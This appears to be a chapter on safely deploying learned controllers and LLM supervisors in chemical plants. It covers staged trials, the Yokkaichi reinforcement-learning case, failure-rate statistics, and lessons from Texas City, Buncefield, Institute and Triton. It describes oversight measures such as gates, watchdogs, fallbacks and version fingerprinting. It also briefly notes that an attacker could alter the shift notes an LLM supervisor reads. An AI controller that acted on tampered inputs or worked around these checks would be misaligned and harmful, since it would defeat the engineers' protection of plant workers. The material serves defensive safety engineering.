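Giving a learned controller authority in stages lets engineers find many of its faults before routine use. The table shows one possible sequence for the vessel. The team should write its criteria before the trial starts, because a team that is behind schedule may be tempted to accept a doubtful result.

| Stage | Start when | Move on when |
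|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The team has listed the limits and hazards | The level stays within 8.5 m in every listed case, including start-ups |
| Factory acceptance test | The supplier has frozen the software version | The actual computer passes every test on simulated signals |
| Fault injection | The watchdog, gate and fallback are in place | Every injected fault produces the planned response in time |
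| Silent running | The controller can read live data but cannot write to the plant | Engineers can explain every large difference from the operators' actions |
| Advice entered by hand | Operators know how to judge and refuse advice | Engineers have investigated every refusal, in all normal modes |
| Limited closed loop | The gate, trip and manual takeover work on the real vessel | An agreed period passes without an unexplained intervention |
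| Routine use | The risk analysis includes the controller's demand rate | The model or plant changes, or demands exceed the assumed rate; testing then resumes |

### What the stages can reveal

A simulator can run thousands of cases, including overfills that nobody would try on a real vessel, but it cannot reveal errors in its own model of the plant.

In a factory acceptance test, the supplier connects the actual computer and software to simulated signals before delivery, while the plant's engineers watch. This can expose swapped signals, slow calculations and wrong units. For example, a policy trained on levels in metres might receive a percentage instead, so a level of 7.5 m in a 10 m tank would arrive as 75. The test does not cover the plant's own wiring, instruments and valves.

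In fault injection, engineers cause faults on purpose, such as freezing the level reading, delaying a message by ten minutes or stopping the policy's program, then check that the watchdog, gate and fallback respond in time. They can do most of this at the factory and repeat the harmless tests on site. The results show how the system responds to a fault but not how often the fault will occur, and they cover only the faults someone thought of.

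In silent running, the controller receives live readings and calculates commands, but these are not sent to the plant. Engineers can see how it handles real noise, missing data and changes of product. But the operators still control the level, so the controller's decisions never affect the level readings it receives. Suppose the operators hold the level at 7.8 m and the policy keeps requesting a rise of 0.02 m per minute. In closed loop, this would add 0.1 m at each decision, and the level would reach 8.5 m after seven decisions unless the policy reduced its requests as the level rose. Silent running cannot show whether it would, because the operators keep the level at 7.8 m.

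Advice that operators enter by hand affects the plant, so engineers can compare the predicted results with the real ones. However, the operators also filter out bad advice. Suppose a controller gives advice every 15 minutes for six months and the operators accept 98% of it, which leaves about 350 refusals. If one refusal in 100 prevented an overfill, the controller acting alone would have caused three or four overfills. Engineers therefore learn more from the refusals than from the acceptance rate. This stage also does not test the automatic link to the valves.

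A limited closed-loop trial tests that link. The owner can narrow the range of permitted commands, run the controller only on day shifts and keep an engineer in the control room. The main weakness is the trial's short duration, since a few weeks may not include a start-up or a heat wave, both of which will eventually occur in routine use, probably with no engineer watching.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

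The fullest public account of such a sequence concerns a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control system supplier Yokogawa. They had to keep the liquid level steady while heating the column with as much waste heat, and as little steam, as possible. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* quotes plant staff who had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional and advanced control.

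The new controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. Yokogawa (2022) lists earlier experiments on a three-tank water rig and a simulated chemical plant. The Yokkaichi project began in August 2020 and went through four steps:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column, and the algorithm learned on it.
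2. They checked the trained model against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. If they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they returned to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and entered the accepted valve settings by hand.
4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model controlled both valves directly for 840 hours, without a manual takeover or off-specification product.

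The test data covered the past year of operation, according to the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries, a Japanese government body for petroleum complex safety. The data included every season, but it recorded how the column responded to valve movements made by the operators, not by the model. The advisory phase was therefore the first real test of the model's choices.

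During closed-loop operation, rule-based limits restricted the model, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remained active. Operators could stop the model and return to conventional control. During the 35 days, several phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. These calls suggest that operators in other trials should know beforehand that they can stop the controller without asking anyone.

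The model then ran for about a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C, before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. In September 2026, Control Global reported more than four years of use, including regular shutdowns, without model-related problems.

Steam use fell by about 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the steam used by the whole plant. The figure also does not show how much a better conventional controller might have saved. All of these results come from the plant and its vendor, which both have an interest in the project's success.

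### What failure-free operation proves

If a controller causes demands at a constant average rate of r a year, the probability that t years pass without one is e^(−rt), which falls to 5% when rt is about 3. After t years without a demand, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/t.

| Operation without a demand | 95% upper bound, demands per year |
|---|---|
| 840 hours | 31 |
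| 1 year | 3 |
| 4 years | 0.75 |
| 30 years | 0.1 |

The 31 demands a year in the first row is an upper bound that 840 good hours cannot rule out, not a forecast. Counting decisions instead of hours gives the same bound. At one decision every 15 minutes, 840 hours contain 3,360 decisions, which gives a bound of about 0.0009 failures per decision, or 31 a year over 35,040 decisions.

If one demand occurs in t years, the bound rises to about 4.7/t, so showing that the rate is at most 0.1 per year would take 47 years instead of 30.

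On the example vessel, an analyst who used the four-year bound of 0.75 could raise the trip's highest acceptable PFD from 0.0005 to 0.00067. The new limit is still in the SIL 3 band, so four good years would save the owner very little protective equipment.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The team counts the right events.** The Yokkaichi reports mention takeovers, product quality and model-related problems. A risk analysis needs the number of times the controller caused a demand on the protection, which the reports do not give.
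- **Future conditions resemble past ones.** The 840 hours fell within five winter weeks and say little about summer.
- **Failures are independent.** If one type of feedstock causes them all, a month without that feedstock is hardly a test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.
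- **The controller stays the same.** On a strict reading, a model update resets t to zero. A plant that retrained its model every year could never show a rate below 3 a year by this method.

The last assumption affects the Yokkaichi figures. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement reported that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but its later customer account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. If that account is right, the 840 hours belong to an earlier version and do not count towards the later one. Staff were already working on another model when the account was written. The bound of 0.75 applies only if one version ran for four years and caused no demands.

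Ten identical vessels running for three years would provide 30 years of operation in total, but if they shared the same feed and weather, they would cover only three years of variation in those conditions.

### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that testing cannot justify the very low failure rates some software needs. Without other evidence, a system that has run for t hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another t. If every failure rate is treated as equally plausible at the start, the probability of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t.

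*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) reports that a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour prompted an earlier paper on the subject. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this requirement would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. The earlier paper also considered combining tests with evidence from good engineering practice and the system's structure, and concluded that this helps but does not solve the problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 nevertheless highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, though the standard recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability.

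A plant controller with an independent trip has a much easier target. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lowest rate an analyst may claim for ordinary control, the same calculation gives 34 years. That period is still longer than a plant is likely to keep one version of a learned controller.

**Prior evidence.** One reply is that engineers never start from complete ignorance, because they have proofs, test results and experience with similar systems. By the simple formula, the Yokkaichi model had an even chance of completing another 840 hours after its first 840, yet the plant reports years of successful use. One success does not refute the formula, but the formula leaves out the simulator work and the six months of advice.

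Conservative Bayesian inference uses such evidence without assuming more than the assessor can justify. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers many possible starting beliefs and calculates the worst-case probability of future operation without failure.

A simple version shows how much this can help. Suppose earlier evidence makes an assessor 90% confident that the vessel's controller causes at most 0.01 demands a year. The least favourable belief consistent with this is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.01 and a 10% chance that it is just above 0.1. After t years without a demand, the odds in favour of the lower rate are

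9 × e^(0.09t)

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after 8.3 years instead of 30. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, reaching 95% takes 33 years. Prior evidence therefore saves time only if it is strong, and the assessor must be able to defend the starting confidence of 90%.

Research on self-driving cars has extended the method to staged trials and to changes in software or operating conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead. A plant could use this to decide whether to allow another month of closed-loop operation. That decision needs far less evidence than a claim about 30 years of operation. The paper also cites work on reusing evidence gathered before a software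 change, provided the assessor can justify certain assumptions, such as that the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats a change of season similarly. The assessor states how confident they are that the new season is at least as safe as the old one, and this determines how much of the earlier evidence counts.

A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant simulates 30 years of operation in 11 days. The resulting bound applies only to the simulated vessel, however long the simulator runs.

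Engineers can also accelerate testing by creating difficult conditions more often than they occur naturally. If the vessel starts up twice a year, 60 start-ups represent 30 years of operation. Sixty without a failure would give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of start-ups go wrong, which is fewer than 0.1 failures a year. This works only for conditions that someone has identified. Heat and vibration, which age electronics faster, would not expose faults in a trained network.

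### Japan's guidelines

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) set a required level for each machine learning component, based on how serious an error could be and how much people are involved. The council does not allow such a component to carry SIL 2 or higher. The table below leaves out a row for minor harm that people could easily avoid.

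| Worst result of an error | AI acts directly | A person confirms | AI only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury or direct damage of at least ¥100 million | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Lesser injury needing treatment, or at least ¥10 million | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
| Very slight injury, or less than ¥10 million | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
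| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher level requires stricter work on the data, model and testing. The plant takes independent protection into account when judging how serious the result could be. An added check that corrects the AI's output can lower the level by one step if engineers designed it to functional safety standards and it is always active.

The table shows why moving from advice to closed loop requires a new assessment. For an error that could cause ¥5 million of damage, the advisory version needs level 0.1. If the same model acts directly, the plant must carry out a full SIL assessment. The council advises companies to consider any plans to move to closed loop when they first set the level.

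The council requires testing before operation, even for reinforcement learning, and again after a model is updated. But it leaves the acceptance criteria to each company and does not require any particular period of failure-free operation. A controller can therefore satisfy the guidelines without evidence for a specific demand rate.

Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* that the company referred to the guidelines when it verified the Yokkaichi model. The Yokogawa manager who proposed that trial and JSR's head of production engineering had worked together on the committee that wrote the guidelines. They knew the guidelines well, but their assessment was not independent.

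### Borouge and Evonik

Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, has tested a Honeywell system at its Ruwais site. *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025) announced the trial in June 2025 as a step towards an AI-driven control room for full-scale operation. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that the companies had completed a proof of concept in live production by January 2026. It describes up to 20% higher efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs as potential gains, not measured results.

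In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced the system as a product, Experion Cognition, with commercial release planned for the third quarter. Honeywell's head of process automation said that it "brings autonomous control rooms into production", while Borouge planned further demonstrations and a study of wider use. In the most specific result, the system predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead in several pilots. When the level in the example vessel is rising at its fastest, five more minutes would double the time operators have to respond before the trip. The value of such warnings depends on how many incidents the system misses and how many false warnings it gives, but Honeywell reports neither. The announcements also omit how long the AI ran and which actions it could take without approval, so they give no basis for bounding its demand rate.

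Evonik reported more modest results in November 2026 from COMPAS, a system that its Oxeno business uses at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models to reproduce the results. The models recommend operating conditions for separating 1-butene, another chemical that is hard to purify, and operators make the final decision. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications, and the team projects a reduction of 9 to 18% in the long term. These are also company figures, and comparing them with Yokkaichi's 40% cannot show whether closed-loop control would save more, because the processes and baselines differ.

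## Keeping protection working: accidents, bypasses, tests and changes

A trial shows only how the vessel's trip, gate and operators perform while it lasts. In later years sensors drift, technicians replace parts, managers raise production, and someone leaves a switch in the wrong position. Investigators have documented such events defeating protection in conventional plants, and most could also happen in a plant with a learned controller.

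HSE's *Out of control* (2003) examines 34 control system incidents. The table gives their primary causes, as summarised in FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*.

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

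More than a third of the incidents were caused by later changes or by operation and maintenance, and checks before start-up cannot rule these causes out. The sample is small, so each incident accounts for about 3 percentage points, and HSE has not revised the analysis since 1995. Changes could well cause a larger share of problems in a plant that retrains its controller every few months.

### Texas City, 2005

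On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 52 m distillation tower. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The level transmitter covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom. Technicians had probably calibrated it for the wrong liquid density, and it showed a falling level while the tower filled.

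| Time | Transmitter reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% of span | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 48 m |

The tower had two high-level alarms. One sounded at 03:09, while the night shift was filling the bottom of the tower, and stayed on until the accident. The other never sounded because worn parts had jammed its separate switch. At 13:14 the liquid overflowed into the pipe at the top. Relief valves sent it to a drum with an open stack, where it spilled out and formed a vapour cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

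The alarm and the operators' response failed, and there was no automatic trip behind them. A model checker could not have found the calibration error. But if an engineer had written the requirement "whenever the level is high, the feed is closed", the check would have failed immediately, because nothing in the control system enforced this. Even a trip that used the faulty transmitter could have prevented the accident. The alarm was set at 72%, and the reading never fell below that during the day, so a trip at the same setting would have kept the feed shut. Operators would not have liked it, because they normally filled the tower well past 72% during start-up. BP would have had to change either that habit or the trip setting.

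A mass balance would have exposed the false level reading. The control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and about 4,100 leaving, when in fact almost nothing was leaving. Even the displayed flows implied that the tower had gained about 2,000 barrels in three hours, yet the displayed level fell. The operators' screen did not show these figures together clearly enough to reveal the imbalance.

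The plant's records would have been poor training data for a learned controller. Most of the 19 start-ups in the previous five years had departed from the written procedure, which called for a level reading of 50%. The operator on duty could not recall a start-up with a level that low. A policy trained to imitate these start-ups would have learned to overfill the bottom of the tower, and the data contained no explosion from which it could have learned that this was dangerous. Engineers should compare operating records with the written limits before using the records for training.

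### Buncefield, 2005

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates Britain's major hazard sites. At 3:05 a.m., the tank's automatic gauge stuck, and its display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. All three of the gauge's alarms used this reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have closed the inlet valves, but it was disabled. Petrol began to spill at 5:37 and exploded soon after 6:00. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days. The bunds leaked, partly because fire destroyed the sealant in their joints.

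The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that the original switches could not be checked in service. The replacement fitted in 2004 had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and leaving it horizontal let the switch work normally. Lowering it disabled the switch, because that position was meant for detecting low levels in other tanks. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor thought it was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. The lever could therefore stay down or fall after a routine test. The manufacturer later added a pin to stop the lever moving below horizontal.

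The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and the operations manager did not know how often this happened. The COMAH Competent Authority found that staff relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, but the switch was often out of action, which made them rely more on the gauge.

Verifying the shutdown logic would not have helped, because the switch never sent a signal for the logic to act on. A runtime monitor would have been more likely to help. If it had raised an alarm after the level reading stayed constant for an hour during filling, the supervisors would have had about 90 minutes before the overflow. But the monitor would have needed data showing that the tank was filling, and the supervisors had no direct flow reading for that pipeline. The gauge system had a function to compare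 planned and actual level movements, but it was not set up correctly for this tank.

Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour, and nobody told the supervisors. A learned controller that assumed the old rate would have overestimated the remaining filling time by more than 60%. The supervisors' screen had a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected. An LLM supervisor that read about this button in the plant's documents would have relied on it, as some staff did. Engineers should test every action on an LLM's permitted list all the way to the valve.

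### Institute, West Virginia, 2008

In August 2008, staff at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute restarted a unit that made the pesticide methomyl, after a long shutdown to install a new control system and replace a 17,000-litre vessel that treated methomyl residue. An interlock was supposed to keep the residue out until the vessel contained clean solvent and was hot enough. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), the operators bypassed the interlock and, while dealing with several equipment faults, failed to add the solvent. The concentrated methomyl reacted out of control and the vessel exploded, killing two workers and injuring eight people.

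Bypassing the interlock had become routine because operators could not follow the written procedure with the vessel's heater, which was too small. Managers had long known about the heater problem, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In House Testimony, CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses*. Bayer had also started the unit before it finished checking the valves and equipment and calibrating the control computer. The operators had too little training on the new system, and the agency judged that its control board was not properly configured.

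A model checker could have proved the interlock's logic correct without preventing the accident, because the proof would have assumed that the interlock was active. If the engineer had included the bypass as an input, the checker would have returned a counterexample in which residue entered a cold vessel without solvent. The engineer could then have provided separate bypasses for temperature and solvent, and blocked the solvent bypass during feeding. Adding the weak heater to the model would probably also have shown that a normal start-up was impossible.

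A plant should avoid introducing a learned controller during such a restart. If the vessel, the screens and the controller are all new, operators cannot easily tell which is behaving strangely, and they cannot return to a familiar way of running the plant. It would be better to restart the unit under conventional control and begin the learned controller's trials once operation is steady.

### The Triton attack, 2017

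In August 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that the malware tried to reprogram the controllers, but their code failed a check and they shut the process down safely. An internal investigation then found the malware. The FBI reports that the attackers had also used it in June, and that the US government attributes the malware to a Russian government research institute.

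The attack reached the layer that is supposed to work when everything else has failed. The PFD calculated for the example vessel's trip does not cover deliberate interference. Someone who controls both the ordinary control system and the trip can cause an overfill and disable the protection at once, so the two failures are no longer independent and their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied.

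A proof about a trip's logic applies only to the program that the engineer checked, not to one that an attacker has put in its place. The plant therefore needs to compare the running program regularly with the approved copy, and it should control who can change the program. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended that operator stations show an alarm whenever the key switch on this type of controller is in its programming position, and that the key be removed and secured.

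The computer that runs a learned controller should not be able to write to the safety system. This is especially important for an LLM supervisor, which reads shift notes and maintenance records that an attacker might be able to alter. The supervisor can still receive the trip's level reading over a one-way link from the safety system.

### Accidents with learned systems

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published investigation of a process plant accident that a learned controller contributed to. The trips under LLM supervision in Alhazmi's experiments were all simulated. The absence of such investigations is weak evidence of safety, because few plants use learned controllers and the owners and vendors who publish results don't have to include near misses.

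The closest comparison comes from road transport. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 investigation found that the automated driving system, which relied on learned perception, detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not predict her path correctly. The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber disabled both while its system was driving to prevent them from interfering with it. The remaining protection was a human operator, who was looking at a phone. The board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's safety management.

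A plant could make the same mistake if a learned controller kept setting off the vessel's trip and someone disabled the trip. When a controller and its protection conflict, engineers should change the controller or reanalyse the limit, and keep the protection active meanwhile. Uber's system also delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The delay used up most of the 1.2 seconds left after the system recognised the danger. Engineers should check any delay in a plant monitor against the time available to respond.

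### Authorised and timed bypasses

Plants sometimes have to bypass a trip, for example to replace a sensor without stopping production. During a bypass, the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1. The vessel's single-channel trip has a PFD of 0.0044 against a target of 0.005, which leaves about 0.0006, or roughly five hours of bypass a year. At Buncefield, staff knew by early April 2004 that the tank's earlier high-level switch did not work, but the tank stayed in use until the new one arrived on 1 July. Those 12 weeks alone would raise a year's average PFD to more than 0.2.

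The two-channel trip that the vessel needs with its learned controller has an even smaller margin. Its PFD is 0.00046 against a target of 0.0005, which allows about 20 minutes a year with both channels bypassed. Technicians should therefore work on one channel at a time. Before the work starts, operators should switch the vessel to its conventional fallback controller, which causes fewer demands on the trip.

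These allowances assume that a demand is equally likely at any hour. The bypass at Institute was in place during start-up, when the interlock was needed, so an average over the year is no guide to the risk of a bypass like that.

For the vessel, a two-hour bypass could work like this:

1. A manager outside the shift team approves it in writing, with the reason, the finishing time and the substitute protection. The substitute could be the fallback controller with a setpoint of 6.0 m, plus an operator who watches a separate level gauge and can close the inlet by hand.
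2. The operators' screen shows the bypass for as long as it lasts, and the shift log records it. If the shift changes, the new team confirms that it knows about the bypass.
3. A timer in the safety system ends the bypass after two hours. If the sensor is still disconnected, the LEVEL_OK signal is missing and the inlet valve closes.
4. A second person checks that the trip works again before the learned controller returns to service.

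The learned controller must not be able to request, approve or extend a bypass. The same rules should cover less obvious bypasses, such as forcing a signal to a fixed value, silencing an alarm or widening the range of permitted setpoints. If someone bypasses the action gate, the control system should automatically switch off the learned controller, because the controller may have learned to rely on the gate.

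Repeated bypasses usually mean something needs redesigning. At Institute, a larger heater would have removed the operators' reason for bypassing the interlock. A plant can count bypass requests for each device and require an engineering review after the third request with the same cause.

### Proof tests that find faults

A proof test is meant to find hidden faults in a safety function. The PFD calculation determines how often to test, but it assumes that the test finds every fault and leaves the equipment working, and neither assumption held in the accidents.

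At Texas City, the drum that received the overflow had a high-level alarm with a damaged float. Technicians usually tested such alarms by pushing the float up with a rod. This showed that the switch and wiring worked, but it hid the damage to the float, which no longer rose properly in liquid. For the vessel, suppose that a yearly test misses 10% of dangerous faults, and that these remain until the owner replaces the trip after ten years. The average PFD is then

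0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.044 = 0.0083

This is almost twice the original figure. Raising real liquid around the sensor, in the vessel or in a connected test chamber, would find more of these faults.

A test can also introduce a fault, as the lever at Buncefield did. If technicians leave the vessel's trip disabled after one test in 100, it stays disabled until the next test, which adds 0.01 to the average PFD:

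0.0044 + 0.01 = 0.0144

Testing twice as often halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged, for a total of 0.0122. If a second person checks the trip after each test and catches nine mistakes in ten, the second term falls to 0.001. With both measures, the PFD is 0.0032, which meets the target of 0.005. A design that makes the mistake impossible, like the manufacturer's later pin, is better still.

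The technician should record how the trip performs before cleaning or adjusting anything, because testing a freshly cleaned valve does little to show whether it would have closed the day before. The test should measure the time from high level to closed valve, so that engineers can compare it with the 41 seconds in the vessel's time budget. If the valve takes 20 seconds to close one year and 28 the next, it is still within its 30-second allowance, but it needs attention.

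Signatures are poor evidence that anyone did the work. At Texas City, instrument technicians had begun to check the critical alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time because the unit was starting. The supervisor then initialled the procedure to mark the checks as complete. The maintenance software also let staff close unfinished jobs. A recorded trend of the level signal and valve position during a test is better evidence because it is much harder to produce without doing the test.

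Equipment can also drop out of the test programme. A safety review at Texas City had concluded that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario because the tower had a level transmitter and alarm. Yet neither was on the refinery's list of critical instruments, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record of work on the transmitter in the previous five years. The test schedule should therefore list, by tag number, every device credited in the vessel's LOPA.

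The learned controller's own safeguards need proof tests too. Engineers can send the gate a forbidden request each month and check that the gate blocks it, or stop the controller's program and time the watchdog's response. The fallback controller is easy to neglect because it may go unused for months. If it develops hidden faults at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and nobody uses it for a year, its average probability of failing when needed is 0.044. Running the vessel on the fallback for a few hours each month reduces this to about 0.004 and gives operators some practice.

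### Changes to the plant

Management of change is a plant's procedure for reviewing modifications before making them. Buncefield held no formal review when it replaced the high-level switches in 2004. Reviewers would typically have asked how the new switch differed from the old one and whether the test procedure had to change. Either question might have led them to find out about the padlock.

The usual exception is replacement in kind, which means replacing a part with an identical one. At Texas City, managers used this term for the 1997 replacement of the drum and stack that later released the liquid. Company policy required a safer closed system when such equipment underwent major modification, with no exception for replacement in kind. Retraining a network changes the weights that determine its behaviour, so a retrained network is not a replacement in kind. A vendor might still describe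 it as one because it has the same inputs, outputs and number of layers.

The next table gives a reasonable starting point for the vessel, using the stages from simulator to routine use. The controller restarts at the stage shown and then repeats all the later ones.

| Change | Restart at | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or valve replaced by an identical one | Routine use | Calibration and a proof test |
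| Same network on a new computer or software library | Factory acceptance test | Outputs for stored inputs match the old ones |
| Sensor of a different type or range | Factory acceptance test | Units, noise, delay and behaviour on failure |
| Change to the gate or fallback, with no wider limits | Fault injection | New proof or model check of the changed code |
| Wider limits in the gate | Simulator | Risk analysis and the trip's time budget |
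| Retrained network | Simulator | All cases, including those the old network passed |
| Edited prompt or plant summary | Simulator | Recorded decisions, with the old and new text |
| New LLM version from the vendor | Simulator | The same cases, the response time and the output format |
| New pump, feedstock or production rate | Simulator | Risk analysis first, then the simulator's own accuracy |
| Move from advice to automatic control | Limited closed loop | Risk analysis, gate, trip and manual takeover |

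The plant can run on the fallback controller during this work. The later stages can be shorter after a small change, but the team should decide beforehand what counts as small. Suppose an engineer corrects one sentence in a prompt and replays 1,000 representative decisions, and the LLM chooses the same action every time. The engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of decisions have changed. For an LLM that decides every two hours, that could still mean up to about 13 changed decisions a year, so a short closed-loop trial would be sensible.

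Temporary changes need a review as well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) lists unevaluated temporary changes among the factors that contributed to the explosion at Institute. An engineer who edits a prompt at night to get past a nuisance alarm may intend to remove the edit in the morning. If the edit has an expiry time, as a bypass does, nobody has to remember to remove it.

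Some changes happen so gradually that nobody decides to make them. Fuel throughput at Buncefield had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, with much of the increase coming after a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. Tanks ran closer to full, and supervisors had less time for each delivery. For the vessel, engineers could compare each year's flows, levels and start-ups with the ranges in the controller's training data. If the outflow exceeded the training range for 2% of the time last year and 15% this year, the plant has moved away from the conditions the controller was trained on, and the controller should go back to the simulator.

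Staffing changes can weaken protection even when the equipment stays the same. BP generally did not review organisational changes at Texas City for their effect on safety, and it had cut the central training department from 28 people to eight. A successful learned controller gives managers a reason to employ fewer operators. The vessel's risk analysis assumes that operators respond correctly to the alarm nine times in ten, so the analyst must recheck that figure before anyone removes an operator's post.

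### Versions of models and prompts

To know whether a learned controller has changed, a plant needs a precise record of what it approved. For a neural network, that record includes the weights, the scaling of each input, the software library and the gate's settings. For an LLM supervisor, it also includes the model version, the prompt, the program that summarises the plant's state, the list of permitted actions and the sampling settings. The summary program can matter as much as the model, as Alhazmi found when the product grade had to be cut.

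A program can calculate a digital fingerprint of all these files and compare it with the approved one whenever the controller starts. If they differ, the vessel stays on its fallback. The control system should also store the version with each decision, so that investigators can see which model or prompt produced a setpoint. Under the *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, HSE's assessors already expect comparable records for safety instrumented systems, including the safety requirements and the testing and commissioning reports.

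This does not fully work for an LLM that runs on a vendor's computers, because the plant cannot inspect the weights. The safest solution is to run a fixed model on site. Otherwise, the contract should guarantee a fixed version and advance notice of its withdrawal. The plant can also check for unannounced updates by sending the LLM the same test cases every day.

Suppose there are 200 cases and the approved model normally gets 95% of them right. The expected score is 190, with a standard deviation of about 3, so an alarm for scores of 180 or below would rarely be false. If an update reduced the accuracy to 85%, the expected score would be 170 and one day's test would detect the change about 98% of the time. If the accuracy fell to 93%, the model would make 40% more mistakes, but the expected score would be 186 and one day's test would detect the change only about 6% of the time. Averaging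 the scores over several weeks would help, but the updated LLM would be controlling setpoints in the meantime.

If the test detects an unannounced update, the control system should switch to the fallback at once, and the new version should start again in the simulator. Returning to the old version is quicker if the vendor still offers it. The old approval remains valid only if the plant, the prompt and the gate have not changed since, so engineers should check all three before restoring the old version.
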